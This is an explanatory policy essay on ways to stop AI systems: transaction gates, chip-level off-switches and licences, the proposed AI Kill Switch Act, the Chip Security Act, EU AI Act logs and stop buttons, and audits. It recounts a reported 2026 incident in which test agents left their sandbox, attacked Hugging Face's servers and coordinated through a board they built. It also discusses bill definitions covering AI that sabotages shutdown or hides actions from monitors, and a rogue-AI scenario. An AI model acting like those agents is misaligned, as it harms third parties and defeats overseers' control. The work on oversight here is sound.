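Neither block depends on anyone's intentions, which is often an advantage. A limit on Knight's total orders would have worked whether the cause was a bug, a thief or a careless trader. An ignition interlock stops a drunk driver from starting the car, however important the journey is.

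Both kinds of block also protect people only while they are in place. Power Peg became dangerous after Knight moved its counter, and most drivers in the older studies reoffended at about the usual rate once their interlocks were removed. A gate around an AI agent probably works the same way. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, a blocking gate had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, so a company that removes its gate because the gate has prevented every accident should expect accidents afterwards. The gate's log could help developers retrain the model, much as interlock logs helped direct drivers into treatment.

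The evidence from trading and driving is most relevant to AI actions whose danger can be measured, for example by the number of records an agent deletes or the amount it pays out in a day. Limits on totals matter as much as limits on single actions. If the retailer's gate blocks only payments over $10,000, an agent can still send $9,000 a hundred times. Rule 15c3-5 deals with this by covering both individual orders and the broker's total exposure.

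The case for blocking is weaker when harm depends on meaning, as with an email that might reveal a confidential plan. A gate could count attachments or look for certain words, but it might have the same problem as the reaction-time tests and stop many harmless emails, because these measures are only loosely related to the danger. Blocking suits drink-driving unusually well because one chemical reading is closely related to the risk of a crash. No comparable reading exists for whether code is malicious or a summary is misleading.

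Even so, a gate can sometimes limit the damage without recognising which actions are harmful. A cap on Knight's positions would have worked without distinguishing good orders from bad ones. Similarly, the retailer can limit its agent to $20,000 of payments a day without knowing which invoices are fraudulent. If the agent is fooled, the retailer loses at most that much each day until somebody notices. However, a genuine $30,000 invoice has to wait for a person. A cap like this can't protect a confidential plan, because the agent could reveal it in one sentence.

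## Off-switches built into AI chips

A chip could cap quantities such as how many calculations it performs or how many other chips it works with, much as the retailer's gate could cap its agent's payments in dollars. Several researchers have proposed building both these limits and off-switches into the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. Both are hardware-enabled mechanisms.

The owner of a data centre can already cut its power. A switch in the chip gives some of that ability to an outsider, such as the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of countries. Such a switch would probably have added little in July 2026, when OpenAI controlled its own computers but was slow to halt them. It might matter much more if the owner had smuggled the chips or refused to stop.

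*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are an attractive place for controls because they are physical objects, which are harder to copy than data and algorithms, and because only a few companies design or make the most advanced ones. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

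### A licence that expires

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes adding a security module, a small protected component, to every high-performance AI chip for data centres. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator issues an operating licence for one particular chip, in a form that nobody else can forge.
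2. The module checks the licence. It also checks that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, is genuine and up to date.
3. If everything is in order, the chip runs until the licence expires.
4. If no new licence has arrived by then, the module blocks the chip.

The issuer triggers the switch by refusing to renew the chip's license. Knight (2024) writes in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that the issuer could be a government or an international regulator. The switch doesn't need a stop command, so a smuggler can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the network. But an honest owner's chip also stops working if the issuer's computers fail for long enough.

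The main drawback is delay. If the issuer decides to cut off a chip at a random point in the licence period, then

**average delay = licence period / 2**

If a regulator decides not to renew a 90-day licence, it takes 45 days on average to expire. Suppose OpenAI's chips had shared one such licence and, on 27 June, when the security tool raised its alert, a regulator had decided not to renew it. The agents first took data from Hugging Face two weeks later, and the chance that the licence would have expired by then is 14/90, or about 16%. A one-day licence would have expired in time, but with licences that short, any failure at the issuer lasting more than a day would stop every customer's chips.

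A licence can also cover a set number of operations instead of a set period. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it calculates and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and has a licence for 10^21. If it runs constantly, the licence lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days. If it runs a tenth of the time, the licence lasts almost four months, and an unused chip keeps its whole allowance. This version doesn't need a trustworthy clock, and the owner can load a new licence without keeping the chip online.

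Much of the technology already exists. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the necessary features, and that iPhones use similar hardware to keep out unauthorised apps. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fix this.

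CNAS suggests starting with firmware licences on exported chips. The next step would be chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, which may be enough where inspectors can visit. Chips that fully resist tampering would come later.

### Rules enforced inside a sealed box

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a more adaptable design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can block or encrypt it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret information and permanently disables the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

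The secure processor's firmware contains the rules. One rule might limit the total computation in a training run, and another might limit how many chips can work together. If the limit were 1,000 chips, the processors could act as an interlock by blocking any more from connecting. Because each processor applies the rules locally, the owner wouldn't have to tell a regulator what the chips were doing. Petrie and colleagues also rule out secret reporting and think the device could work without an outside network connection.

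A set number of authorised parties must sign new firmware to change the rules. The processor could, for example, require an update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. The chip might therefore stop because its owner broke a rule, someone tampered with it, or the parties failed to sign an update.

That last possibility gives the parties a lot of power. If four of five countries have to sign each update, any two could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to an approved basic version that limits only the size of clusters. Chips that missed an update would then keep running, but in smaller clusters.

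When the report appeared in August 2024, a team was building a prototype from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit. It was a starting point for research, and the team didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still called FlexHEG a proposed technology. Petrie and colleagues were confident some version was feasible, but they didn't know whether it could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive.

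### A stop message from outside

A licence or a FlexHEG update takes effect on a schedule. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a switch that acts on command:

1. A trusted monitor outside the AI system decides that the system should stop, and produces a 64-byte encrypted message.
2. The message travels inside ordinary-looking sentences, which a language model has to process before the chip can recover it.
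3. A circuit on the chip watches the data going to memory and picks up the message. The operating system and the AI model can't see this circuit, and it has no software controls that they could use to bypass it.
4. The circuit checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip. It also keeps a counter, so that nobody can record an old message and use it again.
5. If the message is genuine, the circuit slows the chip down or disables it.

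The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or just over a millionth of a second on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. The time to halt is therefore a negligible part of the timing condition, and nearly all the remaining delay comes from the monitor. If the monitor is a person, that delay could still be half an hour.

The circuit stops the chip when a message arrives, so if the message gets lost, the chip presumably keeps running. A designer could instead have the monitor send a "continue" message every minute and have the circuit stop the chip if one failed to arrive. The switch would then be fail-safe, like a train's air brakes, but a two-minute network fault would stop the chip unnecessarily.

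Delivery is the least finished part of the design. Forzani found that statistical analysis can distinguish the sentences that carry a message from ordinary text, and that decoding them looks different from the chip's normal work. Forzani wrote the circuit in hardware description code and verified it for two GPU platforms, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not manufacture a chip. (GPUs are the type of chip that runs most large AI models.) The security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

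| Design | What stops the chip | If the signal fails | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | The issuer refuses to renew | The chip stops when the licence runs out | Commercial features that need better protection |
| FlexHEG | A broken rule, tampering or a missed update | The chip stops or returns to basic rules | A proposal and an early prototype effort |
| Outside monitor | A message from the monitor | The chip presumably keeps running | Verified circuit designs for two GPU platforms |

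### What a chip can check

O'Gara and colleagues list several things hardware could help verify, including how much computation a training run used, which chips were connected and where those chips were located. Hardware can also check that a program carries an approved signature.

Computation is easy to count, and the largest training runs need an enormous amount of it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days, while one chip would need roughly 8,000 years. But each chip in the group would do only 10^21 operations, which would look unremarkable by itself. A limit on training therefore also depends on knowing which chips are working together.

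To check a chip's location, a server sends it a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that only the genuine chip can produce it. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in a forbidden country or the network may be busy. Switching chips off after every slow reply would cause many false stops. A mistaken report does less harm, because someone can investigate before doing anything drastic.

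A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight that chips could, for example, allow a model to run only if it had scored high enough on a safety test. The chip could check that a tester had signed the result, but not whether the test was any good.

None of these checks would help much with a fraudulent email. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes an email of 400 word fragments. At roughly two operations per weight for each fragment, this takes 8 × 10^13 operations, or a fifth of a second on one of the chips above. A fake invoice needs the same amount of computation as a real one of the same length, and both can come from the same chip, in the same place, running the same signed code.

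FlexHEG's secure processor handles everything that leaves the AI chip, so in principle it could read the email. But it couldn't determine whether the retailer owed the money without the retailer's records and probably another AI model to interpret them. It would then have all the difficulties of a gate that has to judge meaning.

### Stopping a chip is different from stopping an action

A chip-level switch is best suited to harms that need many chips or a lot of time. It could make smuggled chips useless, prevent a training run that exceeds an agreed size, or halt a dangerous system whose operator refuses to halt it. A slow switch can be good enough for these jobs. If a training run takes 29 days and the chips need a new licence every day, a regulator can stop the run early by refusing a new licence.

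An off-switch on the chip is much less suited to the retailer's nine-second deletion. The model writes the tool call in a moment and the deletion then happens on the database server, so switching off the AI chip at that point doesn't cancel the call. Forzani's circuit acts almost instantly, but the monitor would have to recognise the dangerous call before it left the chip. A monitor that could do that might as well block the call and leave the chip running, as a gate does.

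A chip-level switch also affects everyone who uses the chip. Suppose a group of chips serves 200 companies and one company's agent starts deleting records. Turning off the chips stops all 200 companies' agents, 199 of them unnecessarily, whereas a gate would block only the call to delete records. An operator who knows this will probably wait for stronger evidence before turning off the chips, which delays the response.

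An off-switch for a system spread over many data centres has to reach all of them. The Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities that an international group of researchers issued in 2025, discusses the difficulty of shutting down distributed systems and the risk of handing over critical tasks to AI. These problems make each other worse. If a hospital and a power company both rely on the same AI service, a regulator may be unable to stop one harmful use of it without cutting off both organisations. Slowing the chips down, or limiting them to small clusters as FlexHEG's basic rules would, might keep essential services running while preventing the largest training runs.

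### The case against

Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, responds to CNAS's proposal and a similar one from RAND, a US research institute. Castro argues that the switches would make American chips more expensive without giving customers anything they want. He also thinks foreign buyers would worry that the US government could shut down their computers at will, just as US officials worry that China could disable connected cars and port cranes in the United States.

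The FlexHEG proposal addresses part of this by sharing control among several parties. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of having its signing key stolen. With a single issuer, there is a 5% chance that a thief can send false instructions. If three of five parties have to sign, and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to about 0.12%, or one in 860. Three-of-five control also makes accidental shutdowns rarer, because the same calculation applies if each party has a 5% chance of being unable to sign an update when it is due. However, a flaw in software that all five parties use could expose every key at once.

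Shared control would also require rival countries to run the system together. It does not help a foreign customer whose licences come from the US government alone, which is the arrangement Castro objects to.

Petrie and colleagues also want the whole design to be open, so that anyone can look for hidden functions and owners can build each update from published code. An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so they propose monitoring the supply chain, for example with random inspections. Offline licences give a chip fewer opportunities to leak its owner's secrets, because it doesn't need a connection, but the issuer can still refuse the next licence.

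In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to mandatory chip security mechanisms. Supporters of the technology accept that a bad design could do harm. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a back door that let officials read private data, as an example of what to avoid.

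The security objection is strongest when many chips depend on one key. Suppose 1,000 data centres have separate switches, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false shutdown in a year. On average, one data centre goes down each year, and its customers can move their work to another. If all 1,000 share one switch with the same failure rate, the average is still one data centre a year. But they all go down together, about once every 1,000 years, and customers have nowhere to move their work.

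Forzani's result suggests that the circuit would cost almost nothing. The enclosures, the protection of secret keys and the occasional false stop would probably cost far more. CNAS argues that the alternative is expensive too, because officials can't tell who holds exported chips and so apply controls to whole countries. They also have to keep widening those controls as better algorithms make weaker chips more useful. If chips let officials verify their location, the US might allow companies to sell them to more customers.

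Castro also points out that China already has a stock of chips and is developing its own. A firmware update can add a licence check to some existing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Newer chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, those from before the requirement would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But they could still do everything they can do now, including training and running powerful models.

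### When there is no switch

In a 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed what governments could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and nobody could turn it off. He considered three last resorts: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one. He judged that all three might fail and could themselves cause great damage.

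An electromagnetic pulse would damage hospital equipment as well as AI chips. Shutting down the internet would cut communications among emergency responders, while copies of the AI could keep running on local machines. Another AI system released to fight the first might also get out of control. Even a slow and leaky licensing system looks attractive compared with these options, because it would affect only AI chips and governments could test it beforehand. But it would have to be in most of the relevant chips before the emergency began.

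### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress has been moving towards requiring exported chips to be tracked, rather than fitted with off-switches. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the bill then proposed would have required location checks and told the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip down or act as a kill switch.

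A House committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, says the revision barred the required mechanisms from affecting how chips work. In June, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that nothing in the text directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

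This means the act doesn't require disabling functions, but chipmakers could still add them voluntarily. The act also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, which a future administration might try to use instead.

The June text would require exported AI chips for data centres to have, within a year of the act becoming law, some way of checking whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Regular inspections, confirmation from a company that Commerce trusts, or location signals could satisfy this requirement. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, and Commerce could not use the act to demand physical changes to chips for location checks. Commerce could also require a report when a check fails or there are signs of tampering.

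Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version of the Act called for "periodic" inspections but didn't require them to be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China, so even an accurate inspection record could soon have been out of date.

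The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November, congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. Agreeing to track chips doesn't contradict Reber's objection to kill switches.

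The Chip Security Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers circulated revised wording that month. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the act in the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who said the negotiators had made minimal changes.

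At that point Congress had not released or passed the final package, so the act was not yet law. The package probably still excludes kill switches, but only the final wording can confirm this. Under the June text, a smuggled chip that failed its location check could keep running while Commerce received a report about it.

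## What the laws require: a switch, a log or an audit

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further than the chip bill by letting the US government order a company to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

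Other laws rely more on records. The European Union's AI Act requires both logs and a means of halting for systems it classes as high-risk. Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028.

### Who would need a switch

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated 13 July and posted by Lieu's office, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It would impose duties on a company that operates such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

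In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith says few companies will reach the revenue threshold. The retailer in the earlier examples wouldn't, although its agent might run on a model from a company that does.

It is less clear whether the act covers developers who let people download their models. They could argue that a download isn't a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) might settle this, because it would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies release their models' weights. Even if the act covered these developers, they couldn't switch off copies that other people run.

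Within 90 days of the act becoming law, DHS would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing outputs,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk,
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. These would make a false stop less disruptive, but the final rule could leave them out.

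The draft does not require testing the switch or set a maximum time for a halt. DHS would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary and could appear three months after the deadline for the rule.

A technical defect also wouldn't count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. A switch that broke once a year and took the full 30 days to repair would be out of order about 8% of the time, plus any time before the company noticed the defect. A company that never tests its switch may not discover a defect until it tries to use the switch.

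### An order that depends on records

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The draft lists four kinds:

- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage,
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down,
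- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism,
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the first kind requires serious harm, so the government could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But somebody would first have to discover that a system was hiding something, and the evidence would usually come from the company's logs. The company would have to report an incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

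A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system sends out about its own operation. It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to verify the company's compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. Records would therefore be needed both to justify the order and to show that the company had obeyed it.

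The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could therefore wait a week for the result, although it could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. If its system earned $50 billion a year, a mistaken week-long shutdown would cost it almost $1 billion in revenue, and the draft provides no compensation.

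The argument for making companies obey a shutdown order first and appeal later is that delaying a justified shutdown for a week could be much worse than carrying out an unjustified one. The argument is weaker when the order comes after the danger has passed.

Violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum fine would exceed its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion earns about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be about 15% of its daily revenue. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. For the largest companies, a court order would probably be a stronger threat than the fines.

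### Would it have covered the July intrusion?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack. The draft makes this doubtful because it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents in the attack were taking the ExploitGym test at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which may not meet that condition.

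A lawyer could argue the other way on both points. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an attack on another company's servers hardly fits that definition. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still claim that exemption. On the second point, OpenAI might become a covered company because of a product it sells, and the draft requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology" of its own. That could include the unreleased research model if it cost enough to develop. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

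California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a narrower exemption. According to *The Law of Stop*, the act counts certain deceptive behaviour by a model as an incident if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and materially increases catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or attacks on strangers. Similar wording in the federal bill would let companies run dangerous tests without reporting every success, but they would still have to report a test that escaped its sandbox. California's act doesn't authorise anyone to interrupt a model.

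Even if the AI Kill Switch Act had covered the intrusion, its 15-day reporting deadline would have come too late. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June instead, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents first took confidential data.

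OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and did so on 19 July. A duty to keep that ability would have changed little in June, when its staff knew about the suspicious activity but let the test continue. The checks after an order might have been more useful, because OpenAI at first missed one version of the model when it shut down the rest.

The draft also doesn't require a gate or any other preventive control, so a company could comply and still let an agent delete a customer's database in nine seconds.

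### The shutdown of June 2026

Lieu's office also cites the government's shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

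The government didn't publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, thinks Commerce most likely relied on export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without first asking for public comments. Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent standard for when to use it.

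The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a standard, but it doesn't fit this case well. Lieu's office says Commerce acted because of the models' advanced hacking capabilities, and under the draft a dangerous capability isn't a covered incident by itself. DHS could have ordered the shutdown only if one of the incidents listed in the draft had also happened. The draft also leaves Commerce's export powers in place, so an administration that wanted to act earlier could still use them.

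### Who should decide?

On 16 September, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy tried to speed a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay.

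A company can usually halt its own system faster than a government can. In July, DHS would have had to learn about the attack from OpenAI or Hugging Face, consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and then send an order to people who already had the switch. But Shavell's argument about liability suggests that a company has too little reason to halt its system when it bears the cost of a false stop and outsiders bear most of the harm. A government's power to order a halt is most useful when a company knows about the danger and refuses to act.

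If the company still refuses after an order, the government may itself struggle to stop the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where it was running, and in two recent events, data centres cut off from the grid kept running on backup power. If companies didn't cooperate, the government's realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system instead of how to stop it.

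Stopping one company's model may also fail to stop an agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen distinguishes the model from the harness, the program that turns the model into an agent. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another company's. Switching wouldn't have mattered for agents running inside OpenAI, but it makes an order to one company less effective against an agent whose harness someone else controls.

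### The case for a mandatory switch

Supporters' simplest argument is that companies shouldn't run powerful systems they may be unable to stop. Rep. Ted Lieu says that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, for example by executing financial transactions or controlling transport, and that powerful systems can resist human intervention. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Lieu's office, points out that no law guarantees companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. He wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to.

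Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a switch would also be good for business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, meaning that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work. The sponsors also want forensic records, so that people can learn from failures.

A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks gives some support to the concern about missing switches. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the survey found 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Most of these organisations probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold, so the bill wouldn't require them to build a switch.

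### False assurance, misuse and disruption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to be safer. The bill is open to this criticism because it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a working switch before an emergency. Knight Capital's annual certification likewise did not prevent its losses.

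Thierer also sees a threat to free speech. He calls a government switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The bill would require that any action be proportionate and that the Secretary report each order to Congress. But a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could claim that its model had hidden an intention, then keep the model offline for days while considering the appeal.

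He also argues that the rules would put American developers at a disadvantage because US law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The draft doesn't exempt foreign companies, so a foreign company that met the thresholds might have the same duties, though enforcing them in China would be much harder.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official, but its definition of a loss-of-control scenario has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover the retailer's agent deleting customer records, if the agent ran on a covered system and neither the retailer nor the developer intended the deletion. The Act could therefore require reports of thousands of ordinary accidents, while the same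 wording might exempt an attack on a real company during a test. DHS would need to set a sensible threshold, or it would have trouble finding the serious reports.

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) describes mandatory kill switches as back doors that would endanger critical infrastructure. The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly convincing, because the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the switch with the company and let DHS issue orders, without giving officials direct access. But Reber's warning that hackers could exploit a switch built into a chip also applies here.

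Shutting down a model, like shutting down shared chips, also affects everyone who relies on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could stop overnight and that unclear standards would make this worse. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks small companies face more risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The bill's option of moving users to an earlier version could help if only the new one is faulty. A hospital, for instance, might lose some accuracy for a week but keep its service running. The hospital would need to practise the change in advance, and the draft doesn't require its AI supplier to offer it.

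### Europe's logs and stop buttons

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is used for, while those in the AI Kill Switch Act depend on development costs and revenue. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and operating critical infrastructure. The retailer's database agent would probably fall outside these categories, even though it could destroy the business.

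Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires something similar of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must normally keep logs for at least six months, about 183 days. In Farhang and Grossklags's data on older security incidents, discovery took 198 days on average, so a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the relevant ones before discovering the incident.

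Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, which is a stricter requirement than cutting the power.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then inform the provider and the authorities. This duty can start before anything has gone wrong, whereas an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident.

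Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and requires something close to an interlock. The deployer generally can't act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This check suits decisions that can wait for two people, such as whether to refuse someone entry to a building, but would be impractical for every tool call an agent makes.

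Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Until then, compliance is voluntary.

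### What an audit could find

People need a reason to use a switch, and a gate needs a rule for what to block, but an auditor can examine behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. Before the summer of 2026, probably nobody at OpenAI had written a rule against agents building their own message board. An outsider who examined the tests in June might have found the board and asked why nobody had suspended the run.

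Audits can also show whether a switch works. Without warning, an auditor could ask the company to halt a test copy of its model, then time the response and search for copies still running. Such a test would have been a good way to find the gap that left one version of OpenAI's research model running until 29 July. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an audit could also start the 30-day repair period for a defect that the company hadn't looked for.

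Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory audits for all developers of the most advanced AI models. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she says oversight is becoming more difficult as models grow more powerful and their reasons for acting become harder to understand. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also propose limits on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit.

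Illinois's annual audits could do both jobs, but a year is a long time between checks. If only the auditor tests a switch and it breaks at a random time, it stays broken for six months on average. In the July intrusion, less than two weeks passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first halt, so a yearly audit would very probably have missed it in progress. Companies would still need to test their own switches often, and the auditor could check the records of those tests and repeat a few.

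The auditor's access matters as much as the timing. OpenAI let outside investigators study its agents' behaviour but left its safeguards out of scope. An audit with the same limits could be accurate and still not show whether the switch worked.

### Where each measure stood in December 2026

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep a switch, and DHS may order its use after an incident | In a House committee |
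| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies keep a switch and decide when to use it | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September, with a House version introduced on 24 September |
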